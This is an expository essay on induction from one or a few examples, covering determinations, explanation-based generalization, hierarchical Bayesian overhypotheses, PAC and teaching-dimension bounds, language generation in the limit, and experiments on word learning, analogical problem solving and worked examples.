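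Norton can reply that a fact licenses an induction whether or not anyone is aware of it. This protects his theory but doesn't help someone who has one barrel of well-preserved fish and wonders whether to salt the rest of the catch. A fact they don't know can make their conclusion correct, but they can know that one barrel is enough only if they already know something about salt and food.

### If nationality determines language

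In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Davies and Russell wanted a computer program to draw conclusions by analogy only when the analogy justified them. They therefore had to state exactly what background knowledge the program needed, which they called a determination. One set of variables determines another when the values of the first fix the values of the second, as an account number in a bank's database fixes the branch that holds the account. They describe their definition as a logical generalisation of the dependencies that database theorists study.

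Suppose that nationality determines native language, and that a traveller meets one Brazilian, Ana, whose native language is Portuguese. Write N(x, n) for "x has nationality n" and L(x, l) for "x's native language is l". The traveller can then reason as follows:

1. N(x, n) ∧ N(y, n) ∧ L(x, l) → L(y, l), for all x, y, n and l. This is the determination. Two people with the same nationality have the same native language.
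2. N(Ana, Brazil).
3. L(Ana, Portuguese).
4. N(Ana, Brazil) ∧ N(y, Brazil) ∧ L(Ana, Portuguese) → L(y, Portuguese), for all y. This is line 1 with Ana in place of x, Brazil in place of n and Portuguese in place of l.
5. N(y, Brazil) → L(y, Portuguese), for all y. This follows from line 4, because lines 2 and 3 supply two of its three conditions.

Line 5 covers every Brazilian and follows from one example. If the first three lines are true, the conclusion has to be true, so *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* describes the analysis as purely deductive.

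Ana is still necessary to the argument. If the traveller had started from "all Brazilians speak Portuguese", meeting Ana would have added nothing. The determination is a weaker premise, since it implies that Brazilians share a native language but not which one. It is also more useful, because the traveller can reuse it in Japan or Hungary after meeting one person in each country.

The first line is false as it stands. Switzerland has four national languages, and some Brazilians grow up speaking an indigenous one. If the traveller knows only that the line is true of most countries, the conclusion is only probable, and its probability depends on how the exceptions are distributed. In a country where 70 per cent of people have one native language and 30 per cent have another, the chance that two randomly chosen citizens share a native language is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If nine of the ten countries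 on the traveller's route have a single native language and the tenth is divided in this way, a guess from one person about another will be right in 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 95.8 per cent of trials. This is the traveller's reliability with one example, on the measure defined earlier. The traveller can raise it by finding out which countries are divided, but not by questioning Ana more carefully.

### Proving why an example has its result

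With a determination, the learner still needs the example to supply a missing fact. In other cases, the learner's background knowledge is complete enough to prove why the example came out as it did. Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli gave a general method for learning from such a proof in *Explanation-Based Generalization* (1986). One of their illustrations is about stacking objects safely.

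The learner starts with a definition, on which it is safe to stack x on y if y isn't fragile or if x is lighter than y. It also has some background theory:

- An object's weight is its volume times its density.
- An end table weighs 5 units unless there is other information.
- One object is lighter than another if its weight is the smaller number.

The single example is a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, and the learner is told that the arrangement is safe.

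1. It proves the result. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the end table weighs 5. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table, so stacking it there is safe.
2. It notes which features of the example the proof used. These are the volume and density of the upper object, and the fact that the lower one is an end table. The proof used neither colour, nor the fact that the upper object is a box.
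3. It replaces the particular objects and measurements with variables wherever the proof would still go through. The volume and density can be any v and d whose product is less than 5. The 5 stays, because it comes from the background theory about end tables.

The result is a new rule: if y is an end table, and x has volume v and density d with v × d < 5, then it is safe to stack x on y. A learner without the theory couldn't have known from this one example whether the colours mattered, because "red things are safe on blue things" fits it just as well.

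The new rule already followed from the definition and the theory, so the box gave the learner no information that it didn't implicitly have. Ana, by contrast, supplied the name of a language. The box only shows the learner which of the theory's many consequences is worth working out. That is still useful, because the learner can't see whether one object is lighter than another, but it can directly check the features that the new rule uses.

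Any mistake in the theory passes into the rule. An end table from a doll's house might weigh 0.2 units, and a learner that applied the new rule to it would wrongly approve a load of 4 units. Mitchell and his colleagues recognised this and discussed theories that are incomplete, inconsistent or too cumbersome to prove anything with. But the learner's proof about the box would look just as convincing with a bad theory as with a good one.

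### Learning the background from earlier cases

The traveller assumed that nationality determines language, and the stacking learner received its theory from a programmer. Such background knowledge can also come from earlier examples, as Goodman discussed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Someone who draws marbles from several bags in a stack finds that each bag contains only one colour, which differs between bags. They then draw one red marble from a new bag in the stack and conclude that the rest of that bag is red. Goodman called "every bag in this stack is uniform in colour" an overhypothesis, because it is a generalisation about which generalisations to expect.

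Suppose someone has drawn four marbles from each of five earlier bags, and the four from each bag match in colour. One overhypothesis, U, is that each bag holds a single colour, black or white with equal probability. Another, M, is that every marble is black or white at random, whichever bag it is in. Under U, the probability of the observed colours is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, because only the colour of each bag is left to chance. Under M it is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The draws are therefore 32,768 times more probable under U, so someone who began by thinking M a thousand times more likely than U would now think U about 33 times more likely than M.

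Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this idea into a model in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (2007). Bags in their model don't have to be either perfectly uniform or completely random. A number α describes how mixed they tend to be, and the learner estimates it from the earlier bags. In the case of two equally common colours, α works like a number of imaginary marbles, half of each colour, that the learner adds to whatever it has drawn from the new bag. After one black marble, the probability that the next is also black is

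(1 + α/2) / (1 + α)

| What earlier bags suggest | α | Probability that the second marble matches the first |
|---|---|---|
| Bags are almost always uniform | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| Bags are mostly uniform | 0.1 | 95.5% |
| Bags vary a good deal | 1 | 75% |
| Bags are usually well mixed | 10 | 54.5% |

In every row, the learner has drawn one marble from the new bag. Its experience of other bags differs between rows, and this is enough to move the prediction from near certainty to little better than a coin toss.

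This could also explain why chemists accept one sample of a new element. They have measured many samples of other elements and found that samples of the same element usually agree. Mill's swans fit the same pattern with a larger α, because anyone who has looked at other kinds of bird knows that colour sometimes varies within a kind. In both cases people learn from many examples of other kinds as well as one example of the new kind, so it is misleading to say that they learn from a single example.

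Overhypotheses partly answer Kelly, because a learner can acquire grounds for induction from observed cases instead of needing them in advance. But the learner in the model must start with some view about which values of α are likely. It must also assume that the new bag is like the earlier ones, because a grue-like rival, "bags are uniform until the sixth", also fits all twenty marbles.

### What one example can't test

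In the ten yes-or-no cases from the counting argument, one example is enough if the learner already knows that all ten have the same answer. That knowledge reduces the 1,024 possible labellings to two, all yes and all no, and a single answer decides between them. Identifying the right labelling takes ten bits of information, and here nine come from background knowledge and one from the example.

When the background and the example together entail the conclusion, the conclusion can be false only if at least one of them is false. If the background has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and the example has a 2 per cent chance of having been recorded incorrectly, the conclusion has at most a 7 per cent chance of being false. The chance may be lower, since a false background can still lead to a true conclusion. For example, a traveller who assumes that nationality determines language everywhere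 will be wrong about Switzerland but right about many other countries. Checking the example can remove the 2 per cent, as when a chemist repeats a doubtful measurement. Most of the remaining risk is in the background, and the example doesn't help reduce it.

Suppose a second learner believes, just as firmly, that the ten answers alternate. This also leaves two labellings, one starting with yes and the other with no. Both learners are then told that case 1 is yes. The first concludes that all ten are yes, and the second that only the odd-numbered cases are. Each has a valid argument from one example to a complete rule, but they disagree about five of the nine unseen cases. If the answers do alternate, the first learner will get only four of those nine right. Case 1 fits both beliefs, so neither learner has reason to suspect a mistake until they see an even-numbered case.

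## How many examples does a learner need?

A learner who is certain that all ten answers are the same needs only one example, because that certainty leaves only two possible rules. Most learners start with more possible rules, and the number of examples they need depends on which rules they are considering and where the examples come from.

In computer science, the hypothesis space is the set of rules that a learner is able or willing to consider. Suppose someone has a rule about the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and a learner is considering the six rules below. The learner hears that 16 fits the rule, and then that 36 does not.

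| Rule | How many numbers fit it | After "16 fits" | After "36 does not fit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | possible | ruled out |
| Odd numbers | 50 | ruled out | ruled out |
| Multiples of four | 25 | possible | ruled out |
| Numbers below 20 | 19 | possible | possible |
| Square numbers | 10 | possible | ruled out |
| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | possible | possible |

The rules that are consistent with the examples form the version space. Here it shrinks from six rules to five and then to two. More examples can only remove rules, so one mislabelled example can permanently remove the intended rule. The intended rule may also have been missing from the hypothesis space from the start. If it is "multiples of eight", both remaining rules are wrong, although they fit everything the learner has heard. If the learner then heard that 24 fits, it would have to reject both rules,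 leaving the version space empty. It would then know that the hypothesis space was too small or that an example was wrong.

### Random examples and any rule that fits

Suppose a learner keeps any rule that fits all the examples. If the examples are independent random draws from the same source as the new cases, we can calculate how many examples make this method reliable. Let m be the number of examples and |H| the number of rules in the hypothesis space. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases.

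1. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it survives all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. There are at most |H| bad rules. The probability that at least one survives is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. To keep that figure down to a chosen small number δ, set |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ and take logarithms:

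m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

This is the basic guarantee of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a model introduced by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Probably" means with probability at least 1 − δ, and "approximately correct" means wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases.

For 10 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. With ten rules, m must be at least 10 × (2.303 + 2.996) = 52.98, so 53 examples are enough. With a thousand rules, 100 are enough, and with a million, 169. Each doubling of the hypothesis space adds only about seven examples. Reducing the error takes many more, with 530 examples needed to reach 1 per cent with ten rules. On the measure of reliability defined earlier, 10 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence implies a reliability of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 per cent.

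With ten rules and five examples, the bound is uninformative. It puts the probability that a bad rule survives at no more than 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9, and a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. The bound doesn't fall below 1 until the 22nd example. Even with a lower target, five examples guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error is below about 65 per cent, whereas random guessing on yes-or-no cases would be wrong about 50 per cent of the time.

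Five examples may still be enough, because the bound is sufficient in the worst case but not always necessary. It has to hold for every possible source of cases, and for hypothesis spaces full of rules whose error rates are barely above the acceptable limit. If the only candidates are "every answer is yes" and "every answer is no", the bound is 37 examples, but one is enough.

A less trivial case has ten switches, some of them secretly wired to a lamp. The lamp is off when all the switches are down, and flipping a wired switch always changes its state. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible wirings, for which the bound asks for 100 examples. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, give an exact formula for problems of this kind. With d switches and n random settings, the probability that only the true wiring survives is

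(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)(1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ) … (1 − 2ᵈ⁻¹⁻ⁿ)

With ten switches, the chance that the examples rule out every wrong wiring is 29 per cent after ten examples and 97 per cent after fifteen. Fifteen are enough because any two wirings disagree on exactly half of all settings, so each example has an even chance of eliminating any given wrong wiring. The number of examples needed here depends on how much the candidate wirings differ, which the bound does not take into account.

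The bound also applies only if the learner fixes the hypothesis space before seeing the examples. Someone who looks at five cases and then writes a rule to fit them can't claim to have considered only one rule. The hypothesis space includes every rule they would have been willing to write if the cases had come out differently, and few people could say how many that is. If a learner excludes no rules, N yes-or-no cases allow 2ᴺ of them, and the bound is about 6.9N + 30 examples. That is more than the number of cases, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead one to expect.

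When a hypothesis space is infinite, ln|H| is infinite too, but the learner may still need few examples. Theorists then use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, a rule of the form "children at least this tall may ride" can admit or refuse any one child, but no such rule admits a shorter child and refuses a taller one, so the VC dimension of these rules is 1 however many height limits there are. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, cite a proof by Blumer and colleagues that the VC dimension, together with the desired accuracy and confidence, determines how many examples PAC learning requires.

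### Examples drawn from the rule's own instances

The PAC learner treats all surviving rules alike. A learner that knows how the examples were produced can make better use of them. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes a game in which a computer program accepts the numbers that satisfy some simple concept. The learner sees a few numbers drawn at random from those the program accepts, and judges which others it would accept.

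If a rule h fits |h| numbers, a random draw produces any particular one of them with probability 1/|h|. For a set X of n examples, all of which fit h, the probability is therefore

P(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

and it is zero if any example fails to fit. Tenenbaum calls the consequence the size principle. Smaller rules give a higher probability to examples that fit them, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

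The single example 16 has a probability of 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers", a ratio of about 8 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Four even numbers picked at random would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries. Someone who initially thought "even numbers" a hundred times more likely than "powers of two" would still favor "even numbers" by 12 to 1 after the first example, but would favor "powers of two" by 48 to 1 after the fourth.

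Tenenbaum's learner predicts whether a new number fits by averaging over the rules, weighted by their current probabilities. If these two rules are the only candidates and start out equally likely, the probability that 10 fits is about 11 per cent after one example and 0.02 per cent after four. People's ratings sharpened in much the same way. Four examples favour one rule less strongly when many candidates are of similar size. The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 suggest a range, but "16 to 23" contains eight numbers and "15 to 24" contains ten, so the examples favour the narrower range by only (10/8)⁴, or 2.4 to 1. Tenenbaum reports that in an experiment with overlapping rectangles instead of number ranges, convergence on the smallest rectangle took about 50 examples.

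The size principle can't work without an inductive bias. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" fits only the four example numbers, so under the size principle its likelihood is (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times that of "powers of two". Tenenbaum's model avoids this conclusion because its 5,083 candidates are all either familiar properties, such as being square or a multiple of seven, or ranges of consecutive numbers. A learner could acquire such a bias from earlier problems, as with the overhypotheses about bags of marbles, but not from the four examples alone.

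It also matters that someone drew the examples from the rule's own instances. If the learner instead picks 16, 8, 2 and 64 and asks whether each one fits, both rules guarantee a yes every time. Both probabilities are then 1, and the ratio stays at 1 to 1 even after all six powers of two, so the smaller rule gains no advantage. To tell the rules apart, the learner must ask about a number such as 10.

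Wason's puzzle shows how a learner can go wrong by assuming that examples were chosen at random. Of the 120 rising triples counted earlier, only three are even numbers rising by two. If 2, 4, 6 had been drawn at random from the triples that fit the rule, it would be 40 times as likely under "even numbers rising by two" as under "any rising numbers". But Wason picked the triple himself, and the narrower rule was wrong.

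### Examples chosen by a helpful teacher

A person who knows the rule can choose examples that reveal it far faster than random ones would. Goldman and Kearns call a series of labelled examples a teaching sequence if exactly one rule in the hypothesis space fits all of it. The teaching dimension of the space is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach. For a hypothesis space C,

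TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

The teacher can assume only that the learner will choose some rule that fits the examples. Goldman and Kearns set this condition to stop the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code, in which showing the number 7 would mean "rule seven".

Suppose the possible rules are all the ranges of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100, of which there are 5,050, and the teacher has "30 to 45" in mind. Four examples are enough:

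- 30 and 45 fit, so the range includes everything between them.
- 29 and 46 do not fit, so it goes no further in either direction.

Without 46, the range "30 to 46" would also fit the examples, and without 29, "29 to 45" would too. If the teacher showed only one number that fits the rule, the range containing just that number would also fit the examples. For 10 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, the PAC bound is 116 random examples, whereas these four identify the rule exactly.

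Goldman and Kearns also work out how to teach rules that combine several conditions. One of their examples has five yes-or-no features, three of which matter. Imagine a bank that lends to residents who have an income and no past default, and that ignores whether they own a car or a pet. A learner who knows only that each feature may be required, forbidden or irrelevant has 3⁵ = 243 rules to consider. The teacher can pick out the right one with five applicants:

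| Past default | Income | Car | Pet | Resident | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | no | yes | granted |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes | granted |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes | refused |
| no | no | no | no | yes | refused |
| no | yes | no | no | no | refused |

The two successful applicants differ in car and pet, so neither can matter. Each refused applicant differs from the first successful one in only one respect, so that respect must matter. By the PAC bound, a learner would need 85 random applicants.

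A learner who can ask questions needs fewer examples than one who gets random examples, but more than one who has a teacher. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares the three cases for a threshold rule, such as the height limit on a ride. With n random examples, the error is roughly proportional to 1/n. If the learner chooses which heights to ask about, halving the uncertain range each time, the error is about 1/2ⁿ. A teacher needs two examples. If the limit is 140 centimetres and heights are in whole centimetres, the teacher shows that a child 139 centimetres tall may not ride and a child 140 centimetres tall may.

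If heights could take any value, no finite set of examples would determine the limit exactly, because other limits would always fit between the tallest child refused and the shortest admitted. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) points to an infinite set of rules with VC dimension 1, none of which has a finite teaching sequence. For most purposes this doesn't matter, because a refused child and an admitted child of nearly the same height locate the limit closely enough.

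Rules without exceptions can be hard to teach. Suppose the candidates are "every number from 1 to 100 fits" and, for each number, "every number fits except this one". One example, that 57 doesn't fit, is enough to teach "every number fits except 57". But to teach that there are no exceptions, the teacher must show all 100 numbers, because each example rules out only one of the other candidates. Goldman and Kearns use a set of rules like this to show that a teaching dimension can be as large as the number of rules minus one. A learner who only wants to be mostly right, however, needs no examples, because any two of these rules differ on at most two numbers.

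In practice, pupils don't wait to see all 100 examples. One ordinary example convinces them that there is no exception, because they assume the teacher would have mentioned one. Later measures, including the recursive teaching dimension, account for this kind of reasoning. They set aside the rules that are easiest to teach, then count the examples needed to distinguish the remaining rules from one another. By that measure, one example is enough for any of the 101 rules. But the pupil's inference depends on the teacher's knowledge and goodwill, and the pupil couldn't tell from the example if either was missing.

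### Getting the answer without the rule

A learner often needs only the answer to one new case, not the whole rule. In the table of six number rules, "numbers below 20" and "powers of two" were both still possible after two examples. Both rules accept 4 and reject 50, so the learner can answer those two cases correctly without knowing which rule is right. The rules disagree about 5 and 32, so the learner can't yet be sure of those. Alpay and Alakkad call a query determined when every rule in the version space gives it the same answer. They use the idea to distinguish answers that follow from the examples in a prompt from answers that a language model is merely more likely to give.

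The lamp, with just three switches, shows how this works when nobody has identified the rule. It is on when only switches 1 and 2 are up, and off when only switches 2 and 3 are up. Two wirings fit these examples, one connecting only switch 1 to the lamp and the other connecting only switches 2 and 3.

| Switches up | If only 1 is wired | If 2 and 3 are wired | Determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | on | on | yes |
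| 1 | on | off | no |
| 2 | off | on | no |
| 3 | off | on | no |
| 1, 2 and 3 | on | off | no |

The two wirings have no switch in common, yet they give the same result for switches 1 and 3. Combining the two examples produces that setting, because switch 2 appears in both and its effects cancel out. Alpay and Alakkad prove more generally that, in problems of this type, the examples determine the answers to exactly those queries that one can build by combining the examples.

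A few examples determine the answers to only a small share of the possible queries. In the ten-switch version, five examples that don't duplicate one another determine only 32 of the 1,024 settings, and nine determine half. A small set of examples can therefore support confident answers about cases close to those it covers and still leave almost everything else open. Similarly, the case of the coat stolen from a hotel cloakroom settles the next theft from a hotel cloakroom under either rule, but it doesn't settle the case of the umbrella in the restaurant.

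Two rules that fit the examples but give different answers to a query are enough to show that the examples are too few to settle it. Finding the smallest set of examples that settles a query can be far harder. Alpay and Alakkad show that this problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

### Examples that only ever fit

The teacher of "30 to 45" needed the negative examples 29 and 46 to rule out wider ranges. In 1967, Gold asked what a learner can achieve without negative examples. In his model, described earlier, an opponent picks a language from a list and must eventually show every string in it, while the learner guesses which language it is. If the opponent also identified strings that don't belong, the learner could guess the first language on the list that fits the examples so far and move on whenever a new example refutes it. Every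 wrong guess would eventually be refuted, but positive examples alone can never refute a language that is too broad, meaning one that contains all the correct strings and some extra ones.

Gold proved that no method can identify every language in the limit, even for quite simple families of languages. *Language Generation in the Limit* proves this using sets of integers in place of languages, and some of those sets are enough to show how the argument works. Suppose the possible rules are "every integer" and, for each k, "every integer from −k upwards".

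1. The opponent lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must at some point guess "from 0 upwards", because the opponent might continue like this for ever, and that would then be the right answer.
2. Once the learner makes that guess, the opponent lists −1 and then carries on upwards from where the list stopped. For the same reason, the learner must eventually guess "from −1 upwards".
3. The opponent then lists −2, and repeats the trick without end.

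The opponent eventually lists every integer, so the right answer is "every integer", but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times. Any method that can identify all the rules with a lower limit therefore fails on "every integer". Dana Angluin later characterised exactly which collections of languages can be identified, and they are very restricted.

Gold's and Tenenbaum's results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how examples are chosen. When examples are drawn at random from a rule's instances, as Tenenbaum assumes, the absence of whole classes of numbers is evidence that the rule excludes them. In Gold's setting, an opponent can withhold the negative numbers for arbitrarily long, so the learner can't conclude anything from their absence.

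In the same paper, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan keep Gold's opponent but ask the learner only for new strings from the language. Suppose the possible rules are all the infinite sequences of equally spaced integers that extend either upwards only or in both directions. The opponent can use the trick just described to stop the learner from identifying the rule. But a learner who has seen 7 and 10 knows that the step is 3 or 1. Under every remaining rule, 13, 16, 19 and so on must belong, just as both wirings gave the same result for switches 1 and 3. Two examples are therefore enough for the learner to generate correct new instances indefinitely, although no number of examples will reliably reveal the rule.

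Sometimes the surviving rules don't agree on any new instance. For example, if each sequence may also include a finite number of stray integers, everything seen so far could be a stray. The learner can still take the largest number seen and add the difference between it and the second largest. Once the opponent has listed two numbers larger than every stray, this always gives a correct answer, though the learner can't tell when that has happened.

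Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some method of generation succeeds for every countable list of infinite languages. At step t, their learner looks at the first t languages on the list and discards any that don't fit the examples. Of the rest, it keeps a language only if every earlier one that fits contains it. Each language it keeps therefore lies inside the one before, and the learner produces a new string from the narrowest. After finitely many steps, the true language is permanently among those kept, so the narrowest is either the true language or contained in it, and every string produced is correct. The learner never discovers which language is true.

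This method sacrifices breadth for correctness, so the learner may end up producing strings from only a small part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early mistakes to hallucination in language models, and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of the possible outputs. They asked whether this trade-off is unavoidable, and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) concludes that it is for a large family of language models and most collections of languages.

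For a finite list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that a fixed number of examples is enough for generation, whichever language the opponent picks and whatever order the strings appear in. No fixed number is enough to identify the language. If the candidates are "all numbers" and "even numbers", the opponent can show a million even numbers and still have either in mind, but a learner who only has to generate can write down new even numbers from the start.

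With an infinite list, there is no such guarantee about the first few attempts. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, consider languages that contain all but a finite number of strings. A learner can generate from any of them in the limit, because its mistakes stop once it has passed the last excluded string. But for any number of rounds T, some such language fits all the examples shown and excludes every string the learner has produced, so the learner makes T mistakes in T rounds.

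The reverse can also happen. Suppose the items come in boxes, with n items in the nth box, and each rule excludes at most one item per box. A learner that knows it must produce twenty items can take them all from one large box and make at most one mistake. Yet Li and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that its mistakes will eventually stop, because a learner that continues forever has to keep opening new boxes.

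## What do people learn from one or two worked examples?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner faces an opponent who can hold back the informative examples for as long as they like. A child learning to talk has more help. A parent points at a dog and says "dog", and the child often learns the word after a few such examples. But the parent rarely mentions what the word doesn't apply to, and the child could also take "dog" to mean "animal", "pet" or perhaps "Dalmatian".

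### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, taught made-up words to see how broadly people would apply them. In the first experiment, 22 students saw a picture, such as a Dalmatian, and were told it was a "fep". They then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures. On later trials they saw three feps, which could be three Dalmatians, three different kinds of dog or three different animals. Other made-up words applied to vegetables and vehicles.

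Xu and Tenenbaum also tested three- and four-year-olds with toys. In the last experiment, 36 children said yes or no to each of ten toys. Terriers replaced the Dalmatians. The table uses the dog example, but the percentages are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles. "Other dogs" means dogs of a different breed from the Dalmatian or terrier.

| Examples of a "fep" | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
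|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian (terrier for children) | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians (terriers) | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

In the first two rows, adults extended "fep" to other dogs 76 per cent of the time after one Dalmatian and 16 per cent after three. A learner who only crossed out refuted rules would show no such drop, because "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" fit three Dalmatians as well as one. The size principle predicts the drop, because seeing three Dalmatians would be a strange coincidence if "fep" meant dog. If the category of dogs counts as twice the size of the category of Dalmatians, one example favours the narrower meaning by 2 to 1, and three favour it by 8 to 1.

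The children could have been responding to how often they heard the word, so in the last experiment the experimenter named the single toy three times. Both groups therefore heard "fep" three times, but the children who had seen only one toy were still much more willing to extend the word to other dogs, so the children seem to have been responding to the number of examples.

In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues reported that the effect disappeared when adults saw the three examples one after another instead of together. In 2018 Molly Lewis and Michael Frank ran 12 experiments with 600 people and reproduced both the original effect and its disappearance. They traced the disagreement to the order of the trials, not the timing of the examples, so the effect appears to be real but sensitive to how the task is set up.

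Adults were almost twice as likely as children to extend a word from one dog to other dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from long experience that new nouns usually name categories about as broad as "dog". This would be an overhypothesis like the one about bags of marbles, but learned from earlier words rather than earlier bags.

The participants were also choosing among categories they mostly already had. A four-year-old who works out that "fep" means dog has attached a new name to a familiar idea, which is much easier than forming a principle for the first time.

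### The fortress and the tumour

Experiments on problem solving come closer to that harder task. Many of them use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has rays that can destroy a patient's stomach tumour. At full strength they would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and at low strength they would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so they are strong only where they meet. About 10 per cent of students find it without help.

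In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. The story is a worked example of the principle that solves the tumour problem, which the students tried next. Holyoak and Koh (1987) report in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* that about 30 per cent of students in a typical experiment of this kind solved the tumour problem after reading the story, and about 75 per cent did after a hint to use it. Many students therefore understood the story well enough to use it but didn't think of doing so until they got the hint.

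Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, tried to help students learn more from a single story by asking them to summarise it, by stating the principle, or by adding a diagram, but none of these helped much. Students did better when they were given a second story, about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a ring of people throw buckets of water at it together, and were asked to describe how the two stories were alike. Stating the principle also helped once students had two stories, and a student project reported by Boyce and colleagues in 2023 replicated this part of Gick and Holyoak's work.

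These experiments changed both the number of stories and whether students compared them. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) separated these two factors in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, using 77 students at the University of Michigan. Everyone read two stories, but for half the students, one was an unrelated story about wine merchants.

| Stories read | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
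|---|---|---|
| Two relevant stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
| Two relevant stories, not compared | 16% | 74% |
| One relevant and one unrelated, compared | 16% | 53% |
| One relevant and one unrelated, not compared | 25% | 30% |

Before the hint, reading a second relevant story didn't help students who didn't compare the two. Comparing the stories tripled the success rate, but the groups were small, and the difference was between nine of 19 students and three of 19. After the hint, the students who hadn't compared the stories caught up. So comparison seems mainly to have helped students see that the stories were relevant, since they could apply the solution about as well without it.

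That benefit was lost when students did a different task between reading the stories and trying the problem. In a second experiment, 97 students read two relevant stories, filled in a questionnaire for a different study, and tried the tumour problem either 30 minutes or a week after the stories. Between 6 and 11 per cent solved it before the hint, no better than students who had read no story, and comparing the stories made no significant difference. With the hint, the total rose to 65 per cent after 30 minutes and 42 per cent after a week. The students had therefore kept much of what they learned, but few used it before the hint.

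Holyoak and Koh found much better transfer when the two problems looked alike. They tested 21 students whose psychology textbook explained the tumour problem and 10 whose textbook didn't. Three to seven days after the first group had discussed it in class, both groups had to work out how to repair the filament of a sealed lightbulb with a laser that would break the glass at full strength. Without any hint, 81 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second found the convergence solution. A laser resembles a ray far more than an army does, and this resemblance brings the earlier problem to mind, though it has nothing to do with why the solution works.

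### What comparison removes

A student who reads only the general's story can't tell which details matter. The solution might depend on the soldiers, the roads or the enemy. A student who compares it with the fire chief's story can match the soldiers to the water and the fortress to the blaze, and extract something like "when one large force can't be used, send many small ones to the target from different directions at once". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this schema abstraction and notes that people may retain the shared structure, especially if someone gives it a name. Without such a schema, people rely on remembering an old case, and Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) point out in *Reviving inert knowledge* that they often fail to recall a relevant one in a new context.

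This is a plausible account of why a second example can teach so much more than the first. In version-space terms, "armies should attack from several sides" fits the first story, and the second story rules it out. But the account also implies that two examples that share an accidental feature should teach less than two that don't, and the evidence for that is weaker. In their second experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak gave some students two military stories, some two fire stories and some one of each, and the combination made no difference to transfer. Few students solved the problem before the hint, so a difference would have been hard to detect at that stage, but the result still doesn't support the account.

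Comparison also makes people think harder about the stories, which might explain some of its benefit. Catrambone and Holyoak tried to control for this by having the students who didn't compare the stories write a second summary, but hardly anyone in either group solved the problem unprompted, so they couldn't tell whether the extra thought mattered. In later experiments students did transfer the solution after a week and a change of setting, but this took three stories instead of two, detailed questions that pointed them to the relevant features, and a reworded tumour problem that emphasised what it had in common with the stories. With these aids, the experimenters were doing a good part of the abstraction for the students.

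### Solved problems in the classroom

Textbooks usually teach a method by setting out each step of a solution and then giving similar problems. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who solved every practice problem themselves with others who studied a worked solution before solving a similar problem. Those who studied worked solutions finished the practice faster. Afterwards they also solved problems of the same type more quickly and with fewer errors, but they did no better on problems with a different structure.

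The benefit has held up well in mathematics teaching. Christina Barbieri and colleagues combined 55 studies in a 2023 meta-analysis and found an average gain of 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average student taught with worked examples ahead of about 68 per cent of the comparison group.

Students also differ in how they study an example. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues asked a small group of students to think aloud as they studied worked problems in mechanics. Those who later solved more problems had more often explained to themselves why a step was allowed and which law it relied on. *Justification of Analogy by Abstraction* (2009) recounts that the weaker students kept going back to earlier problems, read them at length and tried to map them onto the new one. This doesn't establish that explaining the steps caused the better results, because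 students who already understand more physics will find it easier to explain them.

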